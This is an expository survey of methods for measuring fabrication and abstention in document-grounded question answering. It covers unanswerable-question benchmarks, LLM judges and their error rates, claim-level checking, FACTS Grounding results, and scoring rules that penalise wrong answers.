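For ELOQ, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write new questions. The model listed the main claims in a news article. Over several rounds, the researchers hid a third of the list at a time and had the model guess the missing claims. They discarded guesses that the article supported and had the model turn the rest into questions. For an article about injuries to American football players, including Justin Jefferson of the Minnesota Vikings, the model wrote a question about how his catching ability influenced the team's decision to pick him in 2020. The article never discusses this.

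This produced more than 10,000 unanswerable questions from 2,000 articles. People checked a sample of 216 answerable and unanswerable questions and found about 95% correctly labelled. With a plain prompt, the best of six models, all now old, was Llama 3.3 70B, which recognised that the article had no answer in 71% of cases. GPT-3.5 did so in 14%.

ELOQ's prompts may make its questions easier than they look. The last filter uses GPT-4o mini to check whether a question mentions people, places, organisations or other things that are not in the document. The prompt for writing answerable questions forbids such mentions. A model could therefore separate many unanswerable questions from answerable ones by looking for names that are not in the document. The filter might remove a question like "Who designed the library?" because it mentions nothing new.

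For documents with a regular structure, the easiest method is to ask about an entity or field that the test maker knows is absent. If a program generates staff records from a table with no salary column, every question about a salary is unanswerable. Roig also measured fabrication this way. The "unanswerable" labels are reliable as long as the program adds no information that isn't in the table, but a model can pass many of these questions by searching for a name and not finding it.

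### Reasons for having no answer

A question can lack a straightforward answer for several reasons, and "the document does not say" is not always the best reply. The table gives examples for the Harrow Street document. The example in the fourth row requires a second notice with a different opening date.

| Reason | Question | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Who designed the library? | The document does not name a designer. |
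| False premise | Who spoke at the opening in 2019? | It opened in 2021, and the document names no speakers. |
| Ambiguity | How many people does the room seat? | The reading room seats 40 and the children's room 15. |
| Contradiction | When did it open? | One notice gives 4 May 2021 and the other 11 May. |
| Wrong level of detail | At what time did it open on 4 May? | The document gives the date but not the time. |
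| Request for opinion | Is the reading room big enough? | It seats 40, but the document does not assess whether that is enough. |

Questions with false premises need the most care. Peng and colleagues give the example "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die", but Lennon died in New York. A model that only abstained would leave the user believing he died in Liverpool. Correcting the premise is better, provided the correction comes from the document. If the document doesn't mention Lennon's death, the model can only point out that the question assumes something the document doesn't support.

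Many tests would mark a reply wrong for correctly pointing out a question's false premise. Several of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions have false premises. One asks whose extinction made rainforests decline, when the passage states that the extinction of the dinosaurs let them spread. SQuAD 2.0 gives no marks for a correction. That was reasonable for the systems of 2018, which answered by picking a span of text from the passage, but a current model can explain what is wrong with the question. Napolitano and colleagues likewise accept only "No answer". Peng and colleagues instruct their grader to fail any reply that starts by answering "No" to disagree with the question, even if it later explains the confusion. That suits their questions, where the article usually gives no basis for a "No", but it would also fail a reply that correctly denied a false premise.

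Ambiguity and contradiction need different treatment. Joren and colleagues describe a text where Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball. They count the text as sufficient to answer "What sport does Mia play?" because it gives the answer for whichever Mia the user means. A model that abstained because of the ambiguity would withhold useful information. If two documents give different dates for the same event, the reader needs to see both, since choosing one would hide the conflict.

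Some evidence suggests that models also process these cases differently. Lavi and colleagues compared the internal activations of two small models on answerable and unanswerable questions about a passage, and found a pattern that distinguished the two. They then used the same pattern on questions without a passage, adjusting the cut-off for each new test. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 71–79 out of 100 for detecting questions with no settled answer, such as matters of opinion, but only 59–62 for questions with false premises. A model that detects missing facts well may therefore still accept false premises, so it makes sense to report results for the two kinds of question separately.

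### Answers the model already knows

Suppose a leaflet about the Eiffel Tower gives the height and ticket prices but not the opening year. A model asked for the year correctly answers 1889. Under the document-only rule, this answer is a fabrication, just like an invented architect for Harrow Street, even though the model recalled the year and made up the architect. A test based on famous subjects will mix recalled answers with invented ones. This problem is often called contamination, especially when the test questions themselves may have been in the training data.

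Models are especially likely to have seen the answers in training when a test is built on Wikipedia, since developers usually train models on it. Using obscure material doesn't rule this out. When Majmudar and Filatova removed every example from their puzzles, the models still got some answers exactly right, with average scores of 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.15 for Claude and 0.27 for Gemini. The puzzles are available online, so the models may have memorised some answers, but they may also have learned something about the languages in training or guessed well.

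Joren and colleagues tried to remove this effect by filtering out questions that a model answered correctly without any text. Models still answered many of the remaining questions correctly when the text was insufficient. A model that fails to recall a fact once may still have learned it, and a related passage may help the model recall it.

One remedy is to use documents about invented people and places. RepLiQA (2024), which Lavi and colleagues use, consists of documents that people wrote for the test and had not put on the web. One is about a Greenleaf Cafe. If the document doesn't name the cafe's founder but a model does, the model almost certainly invented the name. This protection weakens once the documents are public, because later models may train on them.

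Recent news has a similar weakness. Peng and colleagues collected articles published between January and September 2024, after the training cutoff of most of the models they tested. However, 66 articles predated the cutoff of one model, Mistral 7B v0.3. Models trained since 2024 may have seen any of the articles in the collection.

A third option is to alter a known fact. Joren and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues that replaced names in a text with wrong ones, or had a language model write a text supporting a wrong answer. If the Eiffel Tower leaflet gave the opening year as 1925, an answer of 1925 would have to come from the leaflet, and an answer of 1889 would almost certainly come from training. This separates the two sources better than the other remedies do, but it tests which source the model follows when they conflict, not whether it notices that an answer is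 missing. A model might also reasonably reply that the leaflet gives 1925 but the tower opened in 1889, so the grader needs a rule for that reply.

The test maker could instead ask the model to mark anything that comes from outside the document. An answer such as "The leaflet does not give the year, but the tower opened in 1889" makes clear that the date is not from the leaflet, and is more useful than bare abstention. However, a model may not report its sources accurately. Majmudar and Filatova asked for something similar, a list of the examples behind each answer. Such lists can be partly checked. If a model correctly writes *hoti* after the only example containing it has been removed, no list of the remaining examples can fully explain the answer.

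Newly written fictional documents seem the best choice for measuring fabrication alone, because the model can't recall their contents from training. But they don't show how it will handle a contract or medical guideline that resembles thousands it saw in training, so a thorough test would also include some altered real documents.

### Labelling whether a text is sufficient

Retrieved text is not chosen to include or omit the answer, so each case has to be labeled as sufficient or insufficient. Joren and colleagues used a language model that does this without the reference answer, and a text can count as sufficient even if the answer in it is false. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient,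 while one that only explains broken links is relevant but insufficient.

The definition of sufficiency allows a model to combine facts but not to guess at missing ones. A text that says Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for answering where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for naming his country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. Many annotators would have accepted France as the answer even without that detail.

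Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 question-and-text pairs. A simpler check, whether the reference answer appeared in the text, agreed on 81%. That check fails when a text contains the right name for an unrelated reason or gives the answer in other words.

The labeller may be less accurate on harder questions. It labelled more than half of the MuSiQue cases insufficient, although all of them came from the part of MuSiQue meant to be answerable. Some of those questions may lack support, as the Ye Rongguang example suggests, but the labeller may also have missed valid chains of inference. The 115 checked pairs came from four other datasets, so the 93% figure doesn't show which happened more often. If the labeller was often wrong, the text did support some of the correct answers that models gave from "insufficient" text.

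When the text was insufficient, models generally answered wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on multi-step questions. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the study, report that Gemma, a small Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. The questions with insufficient text may have been harder, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A related passage seems to make the model more likely to answer, even when the passage doesn't contain the answer.

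### When the document is missing altogether

In the extreme case, a user asks about an attachment that failed to upload, and the model should point out that there is no attachment. This is easy to test because the test maker only has to remove the document, and there is little dispute over the labels. Majmudar and Filatova describe GSM8K-Abstain (2025), a test that does much the same to school arithmetic problems, deleting the facts and leaving only the final question.

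Their own puzzles with the examples removed are similar to a question with a missing attachment, since the prompt still asks for translations based strictly on the supplied examples. Out of 53 such puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on 10, Claude on 4 and Gemini on none. With the complete puzzles, Claude had abstained on 13. These counts include cases where a model produced no output, so some abstentions may not have been deliberate, but Claude clearly did not become more cautious when the examples were removed.

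## Detecting fabricated content in an answer

Invented content is hard to catch when it comes with a correct answer. For example, a grader who checks only the opening date will give full marks to "It opened on 4 May 2021, to a design by Ana Ruiz," even if the designer's name is invented.

*Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) includes two answers to the question of when a party's duty to preserve documents ends. Both explain that the duty begins when a party expects a lawsuit and ends when the lawsuit is resolved. One adds that it also ends when the party no longer reasonably expects litigation, which the sources support. The other adds that it also ends when the party files a motion to dismiss, which the sources don't support. The answers differ only in that last clause, but a client who believed the second one might destroy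 evidence during a case.

Whether a test catches that clause depends on how it grades.

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching against a known answer | Direct questions with short answers; unanswerable questions with a fixed abstention phrase | Depends on wording and ignores added claims |
| LLM judge with an answer key | Short answers to all three kinds of question | The key rarely covers added claims |
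| Splitting into claims and checking each | Long answers, including correct ones with invented details | Rewards answers that leave things out |
| People marking unsupported spans | Long answers, and testing the other methods | Slow, and annotators disagree about inferences |

### Comparing an answer with a key

The simplest grader is a program with a list of correct answers. It checks whether the response equals the stored answer, contains it or shares enough words with it. For unanswerable questions, the program can look for an agreed abstention phrase. Roig generated documents from known facts, so a program could score the answers without an LLM judge.

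Word overlap can give correct and incorrect answers the same score, even when the answer is just a date. Suppose the answer key is "4 May 2021" and the scoring program ignores "the". The correct reply "The library opened on 4 May 2021" has six remaining words, three of which match, so its precision is 50%, its recall is 100%, and its F1 score is 0.67. The wrong reply "4 March 2021" matches two of three words, so its precision and recall are both 67%, and its F1 score is also 0.67. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a related problem with longer answers, where automated similarity metrics showed differences between models that were up to 28 times smaller than those people saw.

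An LLM judge handles differences in wording better. It receives the question, the key and the response, and decides whether the response agrees with the key. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash this way to grade responses to questions that require a web search as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Such a judge can accept "fifty-five" or "40 plus 15" for the capacity of the two rooms, which makes it a good choice for inferential questions. For an unanswerable question, the key can state that the document does not give the answer.

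If the answer key contains only the library's opening date, the judge can't tell whether Ana Ruiz designed it. To detect a fabricated architect, the judge also needs the document and instructions to check everything in the response.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer can be partly supported, so graders often split it up. *Response drift across frontier large language models* credits FActScore, a method often used on generated biographies, with breaking a text into atomic claims and checking each against a source. Take the answer "It opened on 4 May 2021, to a design by Ana Ruiz, and its two rooms seat 55." A language model first rewrites it as claims that make sense on their own:

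1. The Harrow Street library opened on 4 May 2021.
2. Ana Ruiz designed the Harrow Street library.
3. The reading room and children's room of the Harrow Street library together seat 55 people.

A checker then compares each claim with the document. The document states the first claim and entails the third by addition, but neither entails nor contradicts the second. Finally, the grader combines the verdicts. The document supports two of the three claims, so the answer's precision is 67%. A test that requires support for every claim would fail the whole answer.

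The difference between those two scores grows with the length of the answer. If 2% of a model's claims are unsupported, and the errors are independent, about a third of its 20-claim answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. A hallucination rate for one-line answers therefore can't be compared with a rate for whole paragraphs.

The checker has to test whether the source entails each claim, because a search for contradictions would miss most fabrications. One method that Trautmann and colleagues tried scores each sentence by how strongly the source contradicts it, so the claim about Ana Ruiz would pass.

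Several of their other methods compare an answer with one source sentence at a time. This works for direct questions, but an inferential answer may depend on two sentences, as in the question about who succeeded Namibia's first president. Checking each claim against the full document avoids this problem but takes more computation. RefChecker, an Amazon tool, sends a language model the whole document again for every claim it extracts.

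Checking only the claims in an answer also favours models that leave facts out. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) compared answers with a complete list of the relevant facts. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, at 0.89, but covered only 46% of the facts. It therefore had the lowest F1 score, at 0.61, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 0.83.

A score that rewards coverage can rank an answer with unsupported claims above one with none. The long-answer test in HalluLens, which is closed-book, combines precision with the number of supported claims relative to a quota. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, set the quota at 32. With that quota, a model that makes 10 claims, all supported, scores 0.48, while one that makes 40 claims, eight of them unsupported, scores 0.89. Readers concerned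 mainly with fabrication would want to see precision and coverage separately.

### RAGTruth and marking by hand

People can also read an answer next to the document and highlight whatever the document does not support. *RAGTruth* (2024) is a large collection of answers marked this way, word by word. Its hallucinations occurred naturally, whereas Trautmann and colleagues had GPT-4o insert subtle errors into correct legal answers.

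*LUMINA* (2025) reports that the collection has 15,090 training items and 2,700 test items. Six models wrote the answers, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. Their tasks were answering questions, summarizing news and turning structured data into text. The annotators divided errors into conflicts with the source and baseless information, and labeled each one evident or subtle. The 2019 opening date would be a conflict, and the name Ana Ruiz would be baseless information.

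The question-answering part has 5,767 responses to 989 questions, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The share of responses with at least one marked span ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model.

Researchers use the marked spans to test automatic detectors. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes the official score, which counts characters. The score therefore depends partly on where people and programs start and stop highlighting. If an annotator highlights "to a design by Ana Ruiz" (23 characters, with spaces) and a detector highlights only "Ana Ruiz" (8), the detector has found the invention, but its recall is 35% and its F1 score is 0.52.

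RAGTruth's measurements of models are now mostly of historical interest, but *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses the dataset to test detectors. If each model wrote about a sixth of the question-answering responses, GPT-4 wrote only about 40 of the hallucinated ones. Most of the errors come from weaker models and may be easier to detect than those current models make.

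Some detectors ignore the document and measure how uncertain the model was while writing. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 such measures on RAGTruth and three closed-book tests, using three small models, and found that the link with hallucination was often weak.

### Small models that check support

Checking answers by hand is too slow for a system that answers thousands of questions a day, and a large judge model adds cost and delay to every answer. A cheaper option is a small model trained only to decide whether a text supports a claim. Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced one such model, MiniCheck, in 2024. AlignScore and Vectara's Hallucination Evaluation Model do a similar job.

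Small checkers vary a lot in accuracy. In the original RAGTruth experiments, a Llama model trained on the collection was competitive with prompted GPT-4, but no method reliably found the exact fabricated spans. Trautmann and colleagues trained two sizes of DeBERTa, a small language model, on 558 examples. On 75 development examples, the larger version was right 73% of the time and the smaller one 49%, which is no better than a coin toss. With so few examples, the 73% could easily be off by ten points. The best method in their study reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported answers) of 0.8. Their 2024 study used legal questions with artificial errors, so its results are a poor guide to how well a checker would work on a current model's answers.

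Small checkers are probably weakest on questions that require inference. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that specialized classifiers either accept only short texts or cannot do the reasoning that some checks require. The researchers used large models as judges instead.

### FACTS Grounding

Google researchers built FACTS Grounding to test whether long answers stay within a supplied document. People wrote 1,719 requests, each about one document or set of reviews from the web. The average text is 2,500 tokens long and the longest is 32,000. The subjects include finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. Some requests are short questions, such as "What did the first circuit conclude?" about a document on medical marijuana prosecutions, while others ask for a summary or a rewrite. Half the requests are public, and the other half are private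 so that developers can't train on them.

FACTS Grounding is mainly a test for invented details in long answers. It avoids requests that need mathematics, logical reasoning or expert knowledge, so it provides little evidence about inference. Every request can be answered from its document, so the test can't measure how often models fabricate answers to unanswerable questions.

To pass, an answer must address the request, and the document must support every claim that needs support. If a model is asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell and replies that the company "faced challenges", the document may support the reply, but it fails because it doesn't give the reasons. Each judge passes or fails the whole answer, and the final score is the average of the judges' pass rates.

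The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An answer failed the first check only if all three rejected it. On 450 answers that people had labelled, each judge was right 67–70% of the time, little better than the 67% expected from giving every answer the more common label. Disqualifying the answers that failed lowered the models' scores by 1–5%.

The second version, released in December 2025, kept the requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues list scores for 15 models, including these:

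| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 score, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4 mini | 29.3% |

Newer models did not always do better. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that required a search and 35% fewer on closed-book questions, but scored five points lower on grounding. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards, listed GPT-5.2 in first place with 76.17% in March 2026. The companies have released newer models since.

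Scores from different panels of judges aren't comparable. The best score in the first version was 83.6%, but the models and the judges have changed since. *Thomson* (2026) runs the 860 public requests with another panel: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly misestimate a low hallucination rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, and a judge flags 90% of those answers and 5% of the clean ones. It flags 18 of the 20 hallucinated answers and 49 of the 980 clean ones. The measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%, and 73% of the flags are false.

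If both error rates are known, the measured rate can be corrected. The observed rate is the detection rate times the true rate, plus the false-alarm rate times the share of clean answers. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the same judge flags 10% of a model's answers, the true rate is (10 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 5.9%.

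The correction is only as accurate as the detection and false-alarm rates it uses. If the judge flagged 4% of answers, the formula would give −1.2%, an impossible result that could come from chance or from a wrong false-alarm rate. If the two rates are close together, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies every error. Both rates are also uncertain because they are usually estimated from a small sample labelled by people. If the 5% false-alarm rate came from 200 clean answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, and an observed 10% would correct to anything from about 9% down to 2%.

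The rates must also come from answers like the ones being graded. FACTS Grounding shows what can happen when they don't. Cheng and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of 320 answers, of which their figures imply about 68 were unsupported. GPT-5 caught 68% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 27% of the supported ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% and wrongly flagged 17%. At these rates, more than half of each judge's flags were false.

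If those rates held for every model, a model that never hallucinated would score about 78%, and one that hallucinated in every answer would score about 42%. GPT-5.2's 76.17% would be almost perfect, but o4 mini's 29.3% would imply an impossible hallucination rate of 135%. Answers that failed to address the request may account for part of the gap. The judges probably also caught more of o4 mini's hallucinations, since an answer with five invented details gives a judge five chances to find one. Even before allowing for such differences, the 78% ceiling is uncertain by about five points, but it still gives reason to doubt that GPT-5.2 hallucinated in nearly a quarter of its answers.

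The judge's prompt can matter as much as the model. When Jacovi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single verdict on each response, it caught only 6% of the unsupported ones. When the prompt required it to label every sentence and quote the supporting text, it caught 68%, but the share of supported responses it wrongly flagged rose from 1% to 17%. The second prompt is clearly more useful for finding hallucinations, yet overall accuracy fell from 85% to 81% because most of the responses were supported. A judge that approved every response would have been right at least 85% of the time.

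Under the sentence-by-sentence prompt, the judge also may not use world knowledge unless it is "truly trivial". A judge following this rule might flag "Tuesday" as unsupported when an answer gives it as the library's opening weekday, so the judge's instructions must also include the test maker's rule about common knowledge.

### Self-preference and disagreement

Judge models may favour their own answers. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than other models' outputs. On the public requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave itself the highest score of the nine models, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each ranked it fourth. But on the private requests, Claude ranked itself fourth.

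Differences in strictness were much larger. For the same model and requests, the three judges' scores differed by 9 to 24 points. GPT-4o was always the strictest, even on its own answers. It passed 72% of its answers to the public requests, while Gemini passed 87% of the same answers. If a test had used only one of these judges, the level of hallucination it reported would have depended heavily on which one it used.

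A panel reduces the influence of any one judge but does not remove a bias that several share. In the December 2025 results, the four highest-scoring models came from Google and OpenAI, the two companies that supplied the judges, and two of the four were themselves judges. Favouritism is not a clear explanation, since OpenAI's o3 and o4 mini came near the bottom, and a preference of about three points would not explain the seven-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. Settling the question would require comparing the judges' errors on each company's answers.

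More recent work gives some reassurance about rankings. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used three small judges to regrade answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to 615 questions about business cases, and concluded that the choice of judge did not significantly change the comparisons between models. However, the study did not test hallucination, and one of its agreement measures ignored the overall level of the scores, so two judges could agree perfectly on that measure even if one reported twice as many errors.

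Better instructions can also make judges agree with people more often. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), which tests models that listen to audio, started with a basic judge prompt and added changes one at a time. A reference rubric for each question helped most. Examples graded by people and a revised prompt helped further, but letting the judge search the web made little difference. The final judge agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other, with a gap of 4.2 percentage points, or 0.08 on kappa.

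The worst figures here for LLM judges come from long answers, where one unsupported clause among dozens decides the verdict. Comparing a short answer such as "55" with an answer key is much easier, and audited judges can agree closely with people on short answers, so it is better to use them where possible. But high agreement is weaker evidence that a judge is good when errors are rare. If 2% of answers contain a fabrication, a judge that never flags anything will agree with a perfect human grader 98% of the time. An audit should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and include enough fabricated answers to measure the detection rate.

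When answers are short, a person can also check every flagged answer. In the example with 1,000 answers, that means reading 67. Removing the 49 false alarms would lower the measured rate from 6.7% to 1.8%, close to the true 2%, but would miss the two fabrications the judge never flagged.

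## Scoring abstention together with accuracy

After a grader marks every response, the test maker has to turn the marks into scores. As an example, three invented models take an invented test with 100 direct, 100 inferential and 100 unanswerable questions. Model A answers readily, Model B is cautious, and Model C always replies that the document does not give the answer.

| Questions | Response | Model A | Model B | Model C |
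|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Correct answer | 95 | 80 | 0 |
| Direct | Wrong answer | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Direct | False refusal | 2 | 18 | 100 |
| Inferential | Correct answer | 85 | 55 | 0 |
| Inferential | Wrong answer | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Inferential | False refusal | 5 | 40 | 100 |
| Unanswerable | Correct abstention | 70 | 95 | 100 |
| Unanswerable | Fabrication | 30 | 5 | 0 |

The simplest score counts correct answers plus abstentions on unanswerable questions. A scores 250 out of 300 (83.3%), B 230 (76.7%) and C 100 (33.3%). A comes first even though it fabricates six times as often as B, because its 45 extra correct answers outnumber its 25 extra fabrications.

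### Rates for each kind of mistake

Several other measures separate what this total combines.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | Fabrications / unanswerable questions | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| False-refusal rate | False refusals / answerable questions | 3.5% | 29% | 100% |
| Coverage | Answers given / all questions | 74.3% | 49% | 0% |
| Accuracy among answers given | Correct answers / answers given | 80.7% | 91.8% | Undefined |
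| Abstention precision | Correct abstentions / all abstentions | 90.9% | 62.1% | 33.3% |
| Abstention recall | Correct abstentions / unanswerable questions | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Abstention F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 79.1% | 75.1% | 50% |

C has the best fabrication rate and the best recall, so neither figure means much alone. Recall is 100% minus the fabrication rate, as long as the grader counts every response to an unanswerable question as either an abstention or a fabrication. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved text, treats coverage as a diagnostic figure and not a goal, since a model can raise it by never abstaining. A perfect model would have a coverage of 66.7% on this test, so A's 74.3% is too high.

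*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets and focuses on abstention recall, because the models it tested generally had high precision. That is reasonable for those models, but focusing on recall would rank C first here.

The names also vary between papers. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of systems that retrieve text, reports an Answerable Attempt Rate, which is 100% minus the false-refusal rate, and a Correct Abstention Rate, which is abstention recall. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) calls the fabrication rate Hallucination-when-Should-Abstain, and counts an answer given from a misleading text as a failure even if it happens to be right. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses "abstention recall" for a different score, which also falls when a model answers an answerable question wrongly. For example, adding A's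 13 wrong answers to the denominator would lower its recall from 70% to 62%.

One fair way to compare models is to set a minimum share of answerable questions they must attempt, then compare how often they correctly abstain. *DeclineCraft* uses an illustrative minimum of 95%, which a model can't meet by refusing everything. Among the settings that meet it, the highest Correct Abstention Rate is 21.0% without retrieved text and 83.3% with a single retrieval step. Curves that vary a confidence cutoff extend this comparison to every level of coverage.

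All these figures depend on identifying abstentions correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly enough to include answers with caveats, so "I'm not certain, but it was probably Ana Ruiz" could count as one. For a reader who wants to know what the Harrow Street document says, that answer is closer to a fabrication. Their judge, a small Llama model, matched human labels on 88% of a sample. If it mislabelled 12% of abstentions as fabrications and 12% of fabrications as abstentions, the measured fabrication rates would be about 35% for A and 16% for B, and the gap would shrink from 25 points to 19.

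Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, excludes refusals on safety grounds from the abstention score. A model that declines to repeat a drug dose from a leaflet may still have found the dose.

### The mix of questions

Suppose the test maker keeps the same three models but makes 60% of the questions unanswerable, with 20% direct and 20% inferential. The share of correct behaviour becomes:

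A: 0.2 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.6 × 70 = 78%

B: 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 55 + 0.6 × 95 = 84%

B now leads, although neither model has changed. If the answerable questions are split equally between direct and inferential, B overtakes A once more than about 47% of the test questions are unanswerable. At SQuAD 2.0's share of about half, B would score 81.3% and A 80%. At QASPER's share of roughly 10%, A would score 88% and B 70%.

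Abstention F1 has the same problem. In the 60% mix, it rises to 81% for A and 89% for B, so their ranking by F1 also reverses. C scores 75% without reading anything.

The fabrication rate stays the same whatever the mix of questions, because it comes from one class of question, but the false-refusal rate varies somewhat because it combines two. B's 29% combines 18% on direct questions with 40% on inferential ones, so a company whose staff mostly look up dates and phone numbers would see a rate closer to 18%. Reporting the two rates separately also helps a developer find the fault. B may be poor at inference, or it may be following a stricter rule about what counts as an inference than the test maker intended.

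A test maker can rarely predict the mix of questions that users will ask. Readers need the rates for each class, not just the total, to redo the sum above with their own shares.

### One model, four hallucination rates

A gave 13 wrong answers and 30 fabrications, for a total of 43 answers that the document does not support. Its "hallucination rate" could be any of the following.

| Denominator | A | B |
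|---|---|---|
| All questions | 43 / 300 = 14.3% | 12 / 300 = 4.0% |
| Answers given | 43 / 223 = 19.3% | 12 / 147 = 8.2% |
| Unanswerable questions, counting only fabrications | 30 / 100 = 30% | 5 / 100 = 5% |
| Responses that are not correct answers | 43 / 120 = 35.8% | 12 / 165 = 7.3% |

The last row looks odd, but it is the definition behind a widely quoted set of figures. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a closed-book benchmark of 6,000 questions run by the company Artificial Analysis. A grading model sorts each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is:

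incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

A has no partially correct answers and 77 abstentions, which gives 43 / (0 + 43 + 77), or 35.8%.

This makes sense in a closed-book test. Every question has an answer, so the denominator contains only questions the model failed to get right, and the rate shows how often it gave a wrong answer to those instead of admitting that it didn't know. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 88%, which is the share of those questions it answered wrongly, not the share of all its answers that were wrong. The Decoder, a news site, explained that a high value indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance. At the benchmark's launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. They gave wrong answers to about 49% and 39% of all questions.

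The most accurate model can still have a high hallucination rate, because the two measures have different denominators. In the newest results, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (the October 2026 version), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, is 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, which gives Fable a rate of roughly 69% (22 / 32). Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

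The formula works poorly on a document-grounded test that includes unanswerable questions. On those questions alone, it gives the fabrication rate. Over the whole test, false refusals increase the denominator and so lower the rate. If A refused 100 of the questions it now answers correctly, its rate would drop from 35.8% to 19.5% with the same 43 hallucinations. Any published hallucination rate should therefore be reported with its denominator.

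### A penalty for wrong answers

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed a more general rule in 2025, after finding that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used the usual right-or-wrong grading. Under their rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The prompt includes the rule and an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds t.

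To see why this works, let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is correct. The expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when its expected score is positive. Multiplying that inequality by (1 − t) gives *p*(1 − t) > (1 − *p*)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −*p*t leaves *p* > t.

With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 points at 70%.

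Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Several examinations, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have done it, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the threshold rule to work by Chow in 1970. Kalai and colleagues contributed by stating the threshold in the prompt and applying the rule to mainstream benchmarks. The prompt in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives the penalty but not the threshold, so the model has to work out when answering has a better expected score than abstaining.

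The rule gives the three invented models these scores on the original 300 questions, assuming that their responses stay the same at every threshold.

| t | Cost of a wrong answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 180 | 135 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 137 | 123 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 51 | 99 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −207 | 27 | 0 |

Model A outscores B by 137 to 123 when t is 0.5, but B outscores A by 99 to 51 when t is 0.75. Their scores are equal when t is about 0.59. When t is 0.9, a user would do better with C, which never answers, than with A, because a model beats constant abstention only if its accuracy among the answers it gives is above t, and A's is 80.7%.

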